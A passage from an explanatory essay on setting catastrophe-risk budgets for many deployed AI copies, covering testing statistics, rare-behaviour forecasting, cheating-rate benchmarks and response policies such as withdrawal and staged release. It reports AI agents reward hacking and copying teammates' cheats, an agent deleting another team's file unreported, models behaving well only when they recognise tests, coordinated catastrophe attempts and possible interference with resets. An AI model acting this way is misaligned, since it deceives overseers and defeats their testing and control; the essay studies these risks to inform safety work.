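The expected-harm rule makes the grid target a million times stricter than the refund target, because a blackout costs a million times as much as a bad refund. Both deployments just meet that rule. The rule against even one failure sets the same target for both, which is absurd for refunds, since the developer would have to make those copies 10 million times more reliable to prevent a $10,000 error.

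The rule in the last row has the opposite problem. Even if every refund copy failed, the loss would be exactly $1 billion, so the rule would allow the developer to lose that much every year. For the grid, the rule sets the same target as the 0.1% limit, which is ten times stricter than the expected-harm rule's target.

Correlation also affects the last rule. If there were a 10% chance that all the refund copies failed together, the expected harm would still be $100 million, but the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes would rise from about $103 million to $1 billion.

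### The case for limiting expected harm

Expected harm is easy to divide and add up. If the harms are additive, a developer can sum it over copies, versions and kinds of harm without knowing how failures are related. The developer can also compare the total with the benefits. If the grid copies prevent $500 million of ordinary power cuts a year, an expected harm of $100 million may be worth accepting. A 0.1% limit on the chance of a blackout would stop the deployment regardless of that benefit.

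Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare AI companies' cybersecurity thresholds, which are worded very differently. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added expected harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative, but their method shows what an auditor would have to measure.

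Limits on the worst case can also lead to strange decisions. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN limit lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Suppose the line limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills *n* or more people to 0.01/*n*. A system with a 0.011% yearly chance of an accident that kills exactly 100 people fails, because the limit for 100 deaths is 0.01%. A second system that is just below the limit for every number of deaths up to 1,000 passes, even though it kills nearly seven times as many people on average and can cause much larger accidents.

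The best reply is that a single average combines losses that people have good reason to treat differently. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which mostly cause small losses. Anterola and colleagues warn that this total isn't comparable to the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to a single incident. The total could be many times $1 billion even if no single attack caused close to that much damage.

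Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected *disutility*, a measure of how bad each outcome is. A regulator could decide that an accident with 1,000 deaths is more than 1,000 times as bad as one death, and then take the average as before. This answers the complaint about treating large and small losses alike, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the result depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

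### The case for limiting the worst case

An average is most meaningful when there will be many years to average over. A company can budget for losing about $100 million a year on refunds, but a society that loses its food supply or its control over AI can't make up for that with savings from earlier years. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that the losses from AI may be *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total. If so, people can learn little from average performance about the events that matter most.

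The estimates are also least reliable for those events. Suppose the grid developer is 90% sure that its yearly risk of a blackout is 0.001%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the system and the risk is really 10%. Its overall estimate is about 1%, and 99.9% of that comes from the possible misunderstanding. If the developer lowered the chance of a misunderstanding from 10% to 1%, the expected harm would fall from $100 million to about $10 million, and it would be hard for anyone to dispute the change.

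Limiting the worst case has the same difficulty. A developer can't show that the chance of a blackout is below 0.1% without estimating that chance, and CVaR averages over the outcomes people know least about. Ignoring probability would be worse, because almost any useful system could conceivably contribute to a disaster. Navaie declines to set a numerical target for AI, arguing that AI lacks aviation's accident records and stable conditions. Navaie instead asks for stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

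A worst-case limit can avoid most of the estimation by restricting what the copies can do. If the grid's equipment prevents the copies, even acting together, from cutting power to more than one district, the developer can calculate the largest possible blackout without knowing how likely any copy is to fail, though it still has to trust the equipment.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes work

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when a developer needs to care only about average behaviour. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that the AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. If they start to behave badly, the developer can collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

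His formal version uses three quantities. *ρ* is the largest difference that a single decision can make to the expected value of the future, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do almost as well as a perfectly aligned one, with a total shortfall of at most a constant times

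*ρk*√*T*

The limit on the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, it is only ten times as large, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. But the guarantee is meaningful only if *ρk*, the damage the systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano notes that researchers can't prove such a limit for neural networks in general, though he expects something similar to hold.

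Deploying more copies can turn low-stakes work into high-stakes work. The running example has 100 million tasks a year. If each task is one decision and weekly retraining corrects the copies, *k* is about 1.9 million. With at most $10 of harm per task, the copies could do up to $19 million of damage before the correction. If the developer deployed 100 times as many copies and still retrained weekly, they could do up to $1.9 billion of damage, even though each decision could still do at most $10 of harm.

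Low stakes alone don't make a deployment safe. Christiano warns that things could still go badly wrong through thousands of tiny changes that people don't understand. Retraining helps only if the developer can recognise bad decisions.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply his distinction to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The training is meant to make the agent honest in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases. Buhl and colleagues argue that being right most of the time is good enough for this job, because sabotaging the research would take several bad actions, a number they call *Z*.

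Suppose each run consists of 1,000 actions, *ε* is 0.1% and *Z* is ten, so the agent takes one bad action per run on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in 9 million. But if the 0.1% is an average over many runs, the agent could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, and the chance of sabotage would be 10% per run. The argument therefore needs either assurance about how errors cluster or a maximum error rate that holds within every run.

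Buhl and colleagues also assume that every error is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it, since they can't tell which mistakes the judge will miss. In their setup, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer resets the data centre after each run. The developer also keeps training the agent during deployment and accepts a finished research paper only if it passes repeated debates about whether it is true.

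Without the resets, bad actions could accumulate. At one per run, ten runs would be enough on average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages because they use the same underlying system. They don't consider the overall argument strong given current techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent didn't avoid certain strategies during training to hide them from its developer.

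The argument doesn't work for the engineering assistant in the Alignment Research Center's example, where *Z* is one because a single suggestion could be catastrophic. With the same 1,000 actions and 0.1% error rate, and again treating every error as the worst possible, the chance of catastrophe in one run is 63%. Reducing it to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one in a million per action. Retraining would not help, because it would come after the catastrophe.

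## Can testing show that a copy meets its target?

In the running example, dividing the budget equally among tasks gives each one a target of one failure in 100 billion. The obvious way to check whether a copy meets this target is to run many test tasks and count the failures. If there are none, the number of tasks limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test task has an independent probability *p* of failing. The chance that *n* tasks all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that chance is below 5%, a clean test would take unusual luck, so a developer that sees one can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest *p* it can't reject is the solution of

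(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean tasks, for example, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%.

Ruling out rates above one in 100 billion takes 300 billion clean tasks, or 3,000 years of the whole deployment's work. A larger deployment wouldn't shorten this. Ten times as many copies would finish 300 billion tasks in 300 years, but the target for each task would also be ten times stricter. Whatever the deployment's size, showing that its yearly risk is below 0.1% takes 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 clean years.

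The developer can run tests faster than customers supply work, but at one cent per task the test would cost $3 billion. The tasks would also have to be simulations, since nobody can allow real catastrophes during a test, and something would have to check every result. If one simulated catastrophe occurred, the test would need about 470 billion tasks. A more affordable test of 10 million tasks, all completed without a catastrophe, would only rule out catastrophe rates above three in 10 million, which would still allow 30 catastrophes a year.

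Software engineers had reached this conclusion by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show that software meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, a single test machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. Butler and Finelli added that combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers can't show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

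Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after *t* years without a failure, the chance of a further *s* years without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). One year without a failure gives an even chance of another. To be 99.9% sure that the next year will be free of failures, the engineer would need 999 years without one.

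### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and that knowledge can shorten the test. Littlewood, Strigini and others developed a cautious way to use it, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineer states only a limited belief, such as a 90% chance that the software has no dangerous faults, and then assumes the worst about everything else.

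Let *c* be the probability, before testing, that a model version is sound and will never cause a catastrophe. Let *f* be the failure rate per task if the version is flawed. After *n* clean test tasks, Bayes' rule gives the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* tasks:

(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>[1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Nobody knows *f*, so the engineer uses the value that makes the answer largest. If *f* is high, the tests would probably have exposed the flaw, and if it is very low, the flaw will probably never matter. When the test is longer than the period of use, the worst value is close to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks the developer tested. At that rate, the flaw appears about once every *n* tasks.

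The table applies this to the running example, where *m* is 100 million tasks and the chance of failure in the coming year must be at most 0.1%.

| Chance that the version is sound, before testing | Clean tasks needed | Years of the deployment's work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 billion | 280 |
| 90% | 3.9 billion | 39 |
| 99% | 320 million | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | None | None |

A developer that is 99% sure of its model before testing needs to test it on only about a thousandth of the 300 billion tasks. But most of the assurance then comes from that initial confidence, which the developer has to justify. Makers of aircraft software can point to precise requirements, reviews of every line of code and sometimes mathematical proofs. An AI developer has no equivalent, because nobody writes a neural network's weights line by line. It could cite the good record of earlier versions, but those versions may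 have had a dangerous flaw that was never triggered.

### Pooling tests across copies

These calculations treat tasks by different copies as interchangeable. That is reasonable if failures are independent, because 1,000 tasks without a failure from each of 100,000 copies are then as informative as 100 million from one copy. It is also reasonable if the copies share a flaw, as long as the test tasks are a random sample of the deployment's tasks.

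Suppose a flawed version fails whenever a task contains a certain trigger. One real task in 10 million contains it, and the deployed copies would meet it about ten times a year. A random sample of 30 million real tasks has a 95% chance of including the trigger. But if the developer's method of writing test tasks never produces it, the version will pass even 300 billion tests whether or not it is flawed. Because that result is equally likely either way, by Bayes' rule it leaves the probability of a flaw unchanged.

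Repeating tests has a milder form of the same weakness. If 100,000 copies all run the same 1,000 test tasks, the developer gets 100 million results but learns about only 1,000 situations.

Tests on isolated copies leave out triggers such as contact with other copies, which may have helped to spread the attack on Hugging Face. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could "reward hack", or cheat to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the experimenters had marked the cheat as accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too.

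Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

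### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model handles safely once might produce a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. The researchers call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1% and one in a billion can both look safe in a single trial.

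Most of the danger often lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger deployment will contain worse queries than a small test, and Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, whose tail gives a straight line.

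As a made-up example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The developer would then expect the worst of 10,000 queries to have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 to have one of about one in 60, although no query in its test had a probability above one in 10,000.

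To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within it. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared these forecasts with the highest probability that any single query reached in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

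The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

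The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The researchers found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful output, because many small probabilities add up. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points in the harder cases where no misaligned answer had reached a probability of 50% in the evaluation set.

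The main limitation for a risk budget is the assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trials, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. Their forecasts also cover increases of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to the running example's 100 million tasks would be a 100,000-fold increase. Even a tenfold error would be a problem for a developer with a 0.1% budget, because a forecast of 0.1% would be compatible with a true risk of 1%.

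Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to measure them with 10 to 20 times fewer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

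Their brute-force results show why single trials are misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave its most likely answer to each. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target. Rewording one request about making someone feel inferior raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is far too small to confirm by repeated sampling. Still, the estimates for many other requests shifted by several powers of ten, so a developer can't assume that a result for one wording holds for others. The method requires the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. So far the researchers have tried it only on models without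 extended reasoning and on single questions rather than long tasks.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's answers. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It finds the prompts that produce the worst behaviour in an initial sample, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each of six steps keeps the worst 10%, the final group represents one prompt in a million.

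Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution that they built from another model's vocabulary, so they describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They note that OpenAI has a simulation with more realistic conversations, but that it loses precision when events are rare enough.

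### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

All of these methods need examples of the bad behaviour, or of something close to it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Its approach starts with a "catastrophe detector", a second neural network that outputs 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Researchers would join the detector to the model to form one larger network, then estimate how often that network outputs 1.

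Testers specify a broad range of inputs as a probability distribution. The method approximates how that distribution changes as it passes through the network, one layer at a time. The simplest version treats the activity in each layer as a bell curve in many dimensions, described by an average and a set of correlations. It uses these to calculate the best bell-curve description of the next layer, and repeats this until the last layer. The final description includes a probability that the detector outputs 1, even if no test input has made it do so.

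For example, suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the estimate is 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. As with the ten safeguards, a common cause could make the true probability vastly higher, for instance if one unusual kind of input activates all 20 features. The Center treats independence as a starting assumption, to be revised when the network's structure gives a reason to, but finding that structure is the hard part. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a suitable detector and that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

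Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated the probability that a small model's top choice for the next word is one particular word, as a measurable stand-in for a catastrophe. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain where those methods go wrong in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling over inputs often fails to find any input that triggers a very rare word, so it estimates a probability of zero. A method based on internal activity splits each recorded pattern in two and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 patterns yield a million. It treats the two parts as independent, which they often aren't, and tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

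Parulekar and Liu instead apply the step-by-step approach to internal activity, moving from ordinary patterns towards those that produce the rare word. In networks of one, two and four layers, they estimated probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>. Their method was usually more accurate than the recombination method when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because its estimates were too high. An estimate that errs upwards may be the better choice for a catastrophe budget.

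These results are still far from what the running example requires. Its target of 10<sup>−11</sup> per task is a hundred times smaller than the smallest of those probabilities, frontier models are much larger than four-layer networks, and a catastrophe is much harder to define than a word.

### Cheating rates and catastrophe rates

Current measurements of misconduct give much larger numbers. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

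| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even the lowest cheating rate is 800 million times the running example's target for a task, but the two numbers measure different things. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, whereas most real tasks may offer less temptation, and a deleted file is not a catastrophe. To estimate the chance that a task ends in catastrophe, a developer would have to multiply three probabilities: that the task gives a copy the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, that the copy misbehaves when it has the opportunity, and that the misbehaviour leads to the catastrophe. The cheating rate is at best a rough guide to the second probability.

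Suppose, pessimistically, that copies misuse catastrophic opportunities as often as they cheat in these scenarios, and that misuse always leads to catastrophe. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the deployment would stay within its 0.1% yearly budget only if such opportunities came up at most about once every eight years. At 62.8%, the limit would be once every 628 years. Copies that cheat more often therefore need much tighter restrictions on what they can access, but we can't tell from the cheating rate alone whether either deployment meets its budget.

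The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The wording of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions, including a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating also makes it harder to judge what a model can do, because a model that cheats may appear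 to solve problems it can't.

### Models that recognise tests

Every statistical bound described so far depends on a copy behaving the same way in tests as in real work. That condition fails for a system that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, as the Alignment Research Center's engineering assistant might.

Suppose a copy recognises a fraction *s* of test tasks and always behaves well on those, but never mistakes a real task for a test. Out of *n* test tasks, only about *n*(1 − *s*) could reveal how it behaves in real work. The rule of three becomes

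*p* ≤ 3 ÷ [*n*(1 − *s*)]

If the copy recognises 99% of tests, the developer needs 100 times as many clean tasks, or 30 trillion in the running example. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean tasks gives any bound. The developer can't infer *s* from the clean results, because a safe model and a dangerous one that recognises every test would produce the same record.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks a scenario is a game might cheat in ways it wouldn't if real people could get hurt. The developer therefore has to find out how the model's behaviour differs between tests and real work, rather than simply add a safety margin in one direction.

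More realistic tests help, and for ordinary work the developer can replay real customers' requests. Realism is hardest to achieve when testing for catastrophic failures, because the developer can't give a copy real control of a power grid to find out whether it would cause a blackout. The developer has to build a simulation, and any detail that reveals it as one might prompt the copy to behave well.

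Training a model on the tests can make its failures harder to detect. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. When an AI misbehaves in a test, the failure is evident and its developer can study it. If the developer then trains the model to pass that kind of test, the model may become better behaved or better at deceiving its testers, and a clean result on the same tests won't show which. At a minimum, the developer should keep a separate set of tests that it never uses in training, and count only those towards the 300 billion.

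Estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's internals might eventually reveal risks that testing misses. The Alignment Research Center points out that even a model that is very good at spotting tests will probably have some small chance of mistaking one for reality. Testers might never see that mistake in any feasible number of runs, but an accurate enough estimate could show that the model is more likely to behave catastrophically than an honest one. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because a model that sometimes decides to cause harm should do so far more often than an honest model would by accident.

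## How do detection and response change the target?

Besides testing its copies, a developer can watch them while they work and stop them if something goes wrong. The plain independence formula leaves out this reaction, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues reject it for a running deployment. They call an AI system's attempt to cause a catastrophe a *catastrophe attempt*, and the developer's plan for reacting to a failed one a *response policy*.

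### Withdrawing every copy after one attempt

In the simplest policy considered, the developer withdraws every copy as soon as it catches a clear and competent attempt. It doesn't run them again until evaluators have reapproved its safety case.

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the chance that the developer catches it in time. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − *s* − *c*, and the deployment carries on until the next one. If attempts come one at a time and their outcomes are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

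*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>*s* + … = *s*/(*s* + *c*)

The sum assumes an unlimited supply of attempts. A limited supply can only lower the chance, so the total risk is at most *s*/(*s* + *c*) times the chance that at least one attempt occurs.

Suppose one attempt succeeds for every 99 the developer catches. Then *s*/(*s* + *c*) is 1%, and a budget of 0.1% allows a 10% chance that at least one attempt occurs during the year.

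The risk depends only on the ratio of successes to catches. A developer that catches 99% of attempts while 1% succeed has the same 1% risk as one that catches 9.9% while 0.1% succeed. In the second case, the other 90% of attempts fail unnoticed, and each can be followed by another attempt.

Both numbers are easier to support than a target of one in 100 million per copy. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring *s* and *c* by staging attempts in a mock environment, with the AI systems using their best available strategies. If the developer caught all 300 staged attempts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of real attempts would succeed, provided the staged attempts were as capable as real ones. The 10% needs a separate argument, for example that the copies are incapable of a competent attempt or can be trusted not to make one.

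### What the number of copies changes

The number of copies affects the result only by changing the chance that at least one attempt occurs. In the table, copies make attempts independently, 1% of attempts succeed, and the developer catches the rest.

| Average number of attempts per year | Risk if the developer blocks attempts but keeps all copies running | Risk if it withdraws every copy after the first catch |
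|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

If the developer runs ten times as many copies, the deployment moves down one row, but with withdrawal the risk never exceeds 1%.

When attempts are rare, withdrawal hardly helps, because there is seldom a second attempt to prevent. Nearly all the protection in the first row comes from blocking 99% of attempts. Withdrawal helps most when one attempt is a sign of many more to come, as with a shared flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a version has a flaw that would lead 1,000 of its copies to make attempts during the year. If the developer blocks 99% of attempts but keeps the copies running, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed if the flaw exists, so the risk is 10%. If it withdraws every copy after the first attempt it catches, the risk is 0.1%. Adding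 copies wouldn't raise this risk, because the chance of any attempt would still be 10%.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the developer can react between one attempt and the next. If 100 copies act within a few minutes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, instead of 1%. This is a realistic concern because about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

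An attempt counts as caught only if the developer stops it before the harm is complete. Suppose the developer notices 99% of attempts, but notices half of those too late. Those late detections count as successful attempts, so the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer stops one rises from 1% to about 50%. A slow review process may be good enough for a harm that takes weeks to develop but useless for one that takes seconds.

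Clymer and colleagues point out that AI systems could also learn about the developer's safeguards from an attempt that fails unnoticed, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed. In the deployment where 0.1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 9.9% and the other 90% fail unnoticed, the overall chance of success is 1%. If one unnoticed failure taught the copies enough that later attempts succeeded once for every nine catches, that chance would rise to about 9%. Clymer and colleagues would allow for this by giving the systems a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

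The last weak point is the developer. Withdrawing a profitable product is expensive, and Clymer and colleagues note that it could itself do great damage once hospitals, power grids or food suppliers depend on the copies. If the developer goes through with the withdrawal only a fraction *w* of the time, the formula becomes

*s*/(*s* + *wc*)

If one attempt succeeds for every 99 that are caught, the chance of a success before the developer withdraws the AI is 1% if the developer withdraws it after every catch, 2% if it does so half the time, and 9% if it does so a tenth of the time.

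False alarms make hesitation more likely. The running example has 100 million tasks a year, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one task in a million would raise an alarm about twice a week. No company would shut down its whole deployment that often. Someone has to judge which alarms are real, and that person will be under pressure to dismiss them. A milder policy might work better if the developer is more likely to follow it. Clymer and colleagues mention withdrawing only some of the copies, or using more computing power for monitoring.

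### Staged release

A developer can also limit how many copies are running when the first attempt comes. In a staged release, it starts with a few copies and adds more as they run without incident. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer that seeks approval to let 1,000 test users try its system. They would require a new assessment before the developer extends the deployment window.

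Here is a hypothetical schedule. There is a 5% chance that the version has a flaw, in which case each copy makes an attempt about once every 1,000 months. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and the safeguards block the others. The developer reviews the records only at the end of each month, so it can't respond to an attempt until then. If it finds an attempt, it withdraws every copy. Otherwise it moves to the next stage.

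| Month | Copies | Chance that the version is flawed, if there have been no attempts so far | Risk added, as estimated before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.050% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.9% | 0.036% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.26% | 0.012% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.002% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The total is just under 0.1%, so the release stays within the yearly budget. Releasing all 100,000 copies in the first month would carry a risk of 3.2%, because a flawed version would make about 100 attempts before the developer looked at the records. The first month uses half the budget, even though the fewest copies are running then, because that is when the developer knows least about the version.

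Staging partly substitutes for reacting quickly. If the developer could respond to each attempt before the next, it could release all the copies on the first day and use only 0.05% of risk.

The schedule works because the flaw produces attempts at the same rate per copy in every stage. But some shared flaws may appear only at scale. A thousand copies might never find a way to coordinate, but 100,000 might, because they form 10,000 times as many pairs that could influence each other. A model might also wait for a wider release before misbehaving. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a second flaw that has no effect until 100,000 copies are running, and then produces attempts at the same rate as the first. The first four months would look the same whether or not the version had this flaw, so its probability would still be 1% at the start of the fifth. That month would add a risk of 0.63%, six times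 the yearly budget. Customers also depend most on the copies at that stage, and withdrawal is hardest.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had to decide whether to withdraw a whole fleet after a warning. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

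The same fault had struck the same aircraft the day before, and that crew landed safely. The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior warning could deal with the failure (FAA, 2022). But a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. The captain didn't record the step that had saved the aircraft, so the next crew never learned of it, and detecting the failure on one flight did not protect the next.

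On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to recover. FlightGlobal reports that the directive did not mention MCAS. On 3 December, the agency finished a formal estimate of the risk to the fleet.

The FAA's method, called TARAM, multiplies three numbers: how many times a fault is expected to occur over the fleet's remaining life, the chance that each occurrence leads to an accident, and the severity of that accident. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives an invented example in which an airliner's entertainment units short-circuit nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. An average of 335 aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, so the FAA should expect about nine more short circuits. The expected number of fatal crashes will stay below 0.02 only if fewer than about one in 440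 short circuits causes a fatal crash.

That 0.02 is the FAA's guideline for passenger fleets. The estimate for the 737 MAX was 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software. That many crashes is 770 times the guideline and amounts to one every two or three years. According to The Columbian, a result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a directive, which it had already done in November.

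Another FAA guideline works like a risk budget that is used up over time. It lets a fleet keep flying while engineers prepare a fix, as long as the expected number of deaths in the meantime is no more than three. At its average lifetime rate, the MAX fleet would have reached three expected deaths in about two weeks. It would have taken longer in 2018, because most of the 4,800 aircraft hadn't been built yet.

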